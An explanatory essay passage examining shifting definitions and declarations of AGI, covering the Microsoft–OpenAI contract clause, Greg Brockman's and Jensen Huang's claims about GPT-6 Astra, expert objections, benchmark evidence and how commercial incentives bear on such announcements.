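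### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

OpenAI is easier to check because it published a definition of AGI in its 2018 Charter and then signed contracts with Microsoft in which money and rights depended on AGI. Willison (2026) traces how these terms changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, using the companies' statements and press reports.

| Date | What the companies agreed | Who would decide that AGI had arrived |
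| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft | Reportedly OpenAI's nonprofit board |
| 2023 | AGI would require systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, according to a later report | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | AGI would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and some of Microsoft's rights | OpenAI, but an independent panel would have to verify it |
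| April 2026 | Payments and licences would run to fixed dates | Nobody needs to |

The $100 billion figure comes from documents OpenAI gave investors, which the technology publication The Information described in December 2024. Under the contract, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to.

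The $100 billion threshold fails as a definition of general intelligence. A program that only designed medicines might earn that much, and a real AGI might never earn it if competitors had equally good machines. The threshold makes more sense as a payment term, since it let investors recover their full return before OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its best technology.

The profit figure probably also made AGI harder to declare. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that OpenAI told investors it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 but still burned through $8 billion in cash and didn't expect to break even until 2030. Few people at OpenAI or Microsoft can have thought that "AGI" meant reaching a certain profit. In March 2023, when OpenAI was nowhere near such profits, Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI.

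Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) noted reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. The new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, gave the final decision to an independent expert panel. If the panel verified AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share agreement with Microsoft would end. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights and its access to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, unless that access had already expired in 2030. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including any built after AGI, until 2032.

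The announcement changed who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI but did not specify the definition they would use. In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that neither the contractual definition of AGI nor the process for making that decision had changed.

Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in the contract.

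Only the 2023 agreement introduced a new definition of AGI, and that definition applied only to the contract. The other changes affected who would decide whether AGI had been reached, or what would follow if it had. The Charter's wording stayed the same throughout, so this history doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its public standard for AGI.

The timing has still made people suspicious. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("In fact, AGI won't arrive the way we imagine", 2026) opens by pointing out that the announcements of AGI came four months after the companies removed AGI from the contract.

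The April agreement had two opposite effects on OpenAI's incentives. It removed a financial reason to declare AGI, because a declaration that the panel upheld would previously have ended the revenue share. But it also removed the risk that the panel would embarrass OpenAI by rejecting a weak claim, so its executives can now say that AGI is here without submitting evidence to anyone.

### What Brockman said about Astra

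OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. When reporters asked Brockman whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model."

Brockman was vaguer about what AGI is. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the launch briefing, where Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether this was an official declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

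Brockman didn't define AGI, so reporters supplied definitions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, put his words "I think we’re there" next to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) wrongly attributed "generally smarter than humans" to the Charter.

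Brockman came closer to giving a criterion in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said Astra's ability to use a computer had "really crossed the threshold for me". Since 2015 he had wanted an AI that could read the pixels on a screen and use a keyboard and mouse, because such a system could attempt anything people do on computers.

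The interviewer suggested that AGI might need to keep learning after its training. Brockman answered that it matters whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, not whether it stores what it learns in its neural network or in notes to itself. That is a sensible standard, and it concerns the ability that Ajeya Cotra and Dwarkesh Patel found missing in earlier models. Someone could test for this ability by giving Astra the same office job for two months and comparing how often a manager has to correct it in the first week and the last. Brockman didn't cite any results of this kind.

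He also admitted that OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived, but that "it hasn’t played out like that at all." He now thinks that either the previous model, Astra or the next one will "cross most people’s AGI threshold." This prediction is about public opinion, so a survey could test it.

OpenAI has made no clear statement replacing its old standard for AGI with an easier one. The Charter introduces its definition with the words "by which we mean", so meeting the definition is necessary as well as sufficient. Astra meets it only on a generous reading, and Brockman announced AGI anyway. But he called this his personal view and left others to decide for themselves. The company's official account didn't use the term AGI at the launch, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI's launch page presents Astra mainly through its test results.

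OpenAI avoided applying its own standard. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's test of how well models do professional tasks. A high score wouldn't have been enough to meet the Charter's definition, but GDPval is the company's most relevant test, and leaving it out made Brockman's claim harder to check.

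### Three statements from Jensen Huang

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been less consistent. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. He added that Fridman had asked for a billion but "didn't say forever", so a company that briefly reached that value would count. Later in the podcast, he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

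Fridman's test is both too hard, since hardly anyone can build a billion-dollar company, and too narrow, since building one doesn't require most of what people can do. Huang gave no example of an AI that had built one. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Gil Luria as saying in September that such a business was still "a hypothetical."

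TechSpot reported that on an earnings call in August, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. The second claim is hard to understand, since a machine that is intelligent only at certain tasks is narrow AI.

On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang congratulated OpenAI and said that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would soon be running. He didn't define AGI or mention the billion-dollar company.

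Marcus answered within hours. According to Forrester, he said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." The first complaint is right. Huang had accepted Fridman's test in March, but only as something AI could already pass, so he never set a standard that he later had to lower. But he has used "AGI" in at least three ways in six months, and readers can't tell from his September post what Astra would have had to fail at for him not to write it.

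### Altman and the experts who disagreed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described AGI both as a definite goal and as a useless term. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and at about the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term." In an interview around the time of Astra's launch, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

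He could consistently believe that OpenAI has a clear idea of AGI and that everyone else uses the word carelessly. In that case, it would help if he said what the traditional understanding was and whether Astra fits it. Otherwise he invites the same suspicion as sceptics who call the term meaningless just as machines get close to it. However, he was already complaining about the word 20 months before Astra, so he didn't invent the complaint for the launch.

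Outside experts had different reasons for doubting the announcements. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a fair challenge because a child could do the tasks, but Walsh didn't name any. His standard is also higher than the Charter's, whose word "most" allows for some silly failures.

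Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. She asked why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence, and which humans a machine has to be smarter than, and at what. She doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good reason to accept neither the announcement nor a flat denial.

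The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding." He gave the example of asking a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, which it did, but only after he had supervised it for three hours. He was using GPT-5.6, so the example is weak evidence about Astra.

His main argument is that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, interest rates after inflation should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10 percent a year would mean rates near 10 percent, and they are nowhere near that. This is useful evidence about what investors expect, and it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence. But it is evidence only against an economic transformation, because a machine could be as capable as an ordinary person and still be too expensive,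 too slow to spread or too heavily regulated to cause one.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, a week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers who study general intelligence, published a more systematic response. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold", so it collected tests researchers had already proposed and looked for evidence of how Astra performed on each.

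For some tests, including Turing's imitation game, it found only results from earlier GPT models. A newer model from the same company would probably do at least as well at conversation, but that is an inference. For other abilities, nobody had tested Astra directly.

The scores that do exist are uneven. Astra gets 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and, with tools, 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. It scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the ability that impressed Brockman most. Without a human score on the same tasks, we can't tell whether an ordinary office worker would do better.

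The Society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. Anyone who cites the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI therefore credits it with another system's work. The proof is still good evidence of what OpenAI can build, and so of how soon a single system might do all of these things.

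A list like this can't settle whether AGI has arrived. Some of its tests involve robots or driving, and being on the list doesn't make them requirements for AGI. But Brockman and Huang could easily have made their statements checkable by picking any test on the list, saying why it mattered and reporting how Astra did.

### How much commercial interest matters

Critics often answer announcements like Huang's by pointing to the company's financial interests. According to The Next Web, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers. The 400,000 chips in Huang's post are sales that Nvidia had yet to record. The article adds that "none of that makes the claim false."

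Bayes' rule shows why an announcement that AGI has arrived is weak evidence, but not counterevidence, when it comes from someone who stands to gain from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 10 percent chance that AGI has arrived. A disinterested expert would announce it 90 percent of the time if it had arrived and 10 percent of the time if it hadn't. An executive with chips to sell would also announce it 90 percent of the time if it had arrived, but 60 percent of the time if it hadn't. The expert's announcement should raise your estimate from 10 to 50 percent. The executive's should raise it only to about 14 percent, because the executive is only somewhat more likely to make the announcement when it's true.

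It is also unclear whether commercial interests would lead companies to declare AGI early or late. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that companies profit from keeping AGI just over the horizon, because its promise justifies more spending on chips and data centres. The institute calls AGI an "ever-shifting goalpost". If it is right, companies should want to delay the announcement. Microsoft also had a good reason to want a high bar for AGI, since it stood to lose rights and payments when OpenAI reached it. If money can explain why a company says AGI is near, here or far away, then knowing that the company has a financial interest tells us little about which is true.

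Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in an essay and said he expected voluntary slowdowns in AI development to become common. His essay doesn't contradict Huang's post, although The Next Web presents it as a disagreement. Pachocki argued that no company had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to continue at full speed, and someone who thought AGI had arrived could agree with him.

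Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has a reputation for doubting language models and a bet that depends on how well they perform by the end of 2027. As with Huang, this is a reason to examine his arguments instead of trusting his conclusion.

### AGI as superintelligence

Some people have instead raised the bar for AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many of them use the term to mean superintelligence. The two ideas were closely linked from the beginning. Goertzel told Musser that the AGI pioneers fully expected machines to surpass people eventually, because "The human level is an arbitrary point." But they treated human-level AGI as an earlier stage, and Kahn reports that most AI researchers still consider AGI and superintelligence separate milestones.

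OpenAI's definitions have added to the confusion over whether AGI must match humans or surpass them. One requires a machine to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and another, "generally smarter than humans", sounds even more demanding. Legg's definition requires less. He told The Atlantic's Nick Thompson in 2025 that an AGI is an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", and called this "the natural minimum bar."

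Journalists sometimes raise the bar by accident. Roytburg cites the definition of AGI that compares a machine with a well-educated adult, then says Marcus and Miles Brundage's list of ten tasks makes this definition tangible, because a well-educated adult can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Almost no well-educated adults can do this, and Marcus and Brundage never said that an AGI would need to manage all ten tasks.

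Forrester thinks Marcus does this deliberately. It says he helped develop the well-educated-adult definition but "then shifted the debate" to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The dates don't support this. He and Brundage published the ten tasks in December 2024, the year before the definition came out, so he was returning to an older, harder list that he had never withdrawn. Forrester still has a reasonable complaint, because Marcus has endorsed two standards of different difficulty and cited the harder one against Huang. He could answer it by saying how Astra does on the easier one.

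Someone can also exploit both meanings without changing any definition. According to the AI Now Institute, people in the industry present AGI as a technology that will solve humanity's hardest problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued that AI's energy use is justified because AGI offers the best chance of solving climate change. If a company raised money on that promise and then announced AGI because its model could fill in spreadsheets and book a tennis court, its investors would have good reason to feel misled, even if the model met a respectable definition. To show that a company had done this, critics would need to find the same people using both meanings. Schmidt's promise and Brockman's announcement don't show this, because they came from different people.
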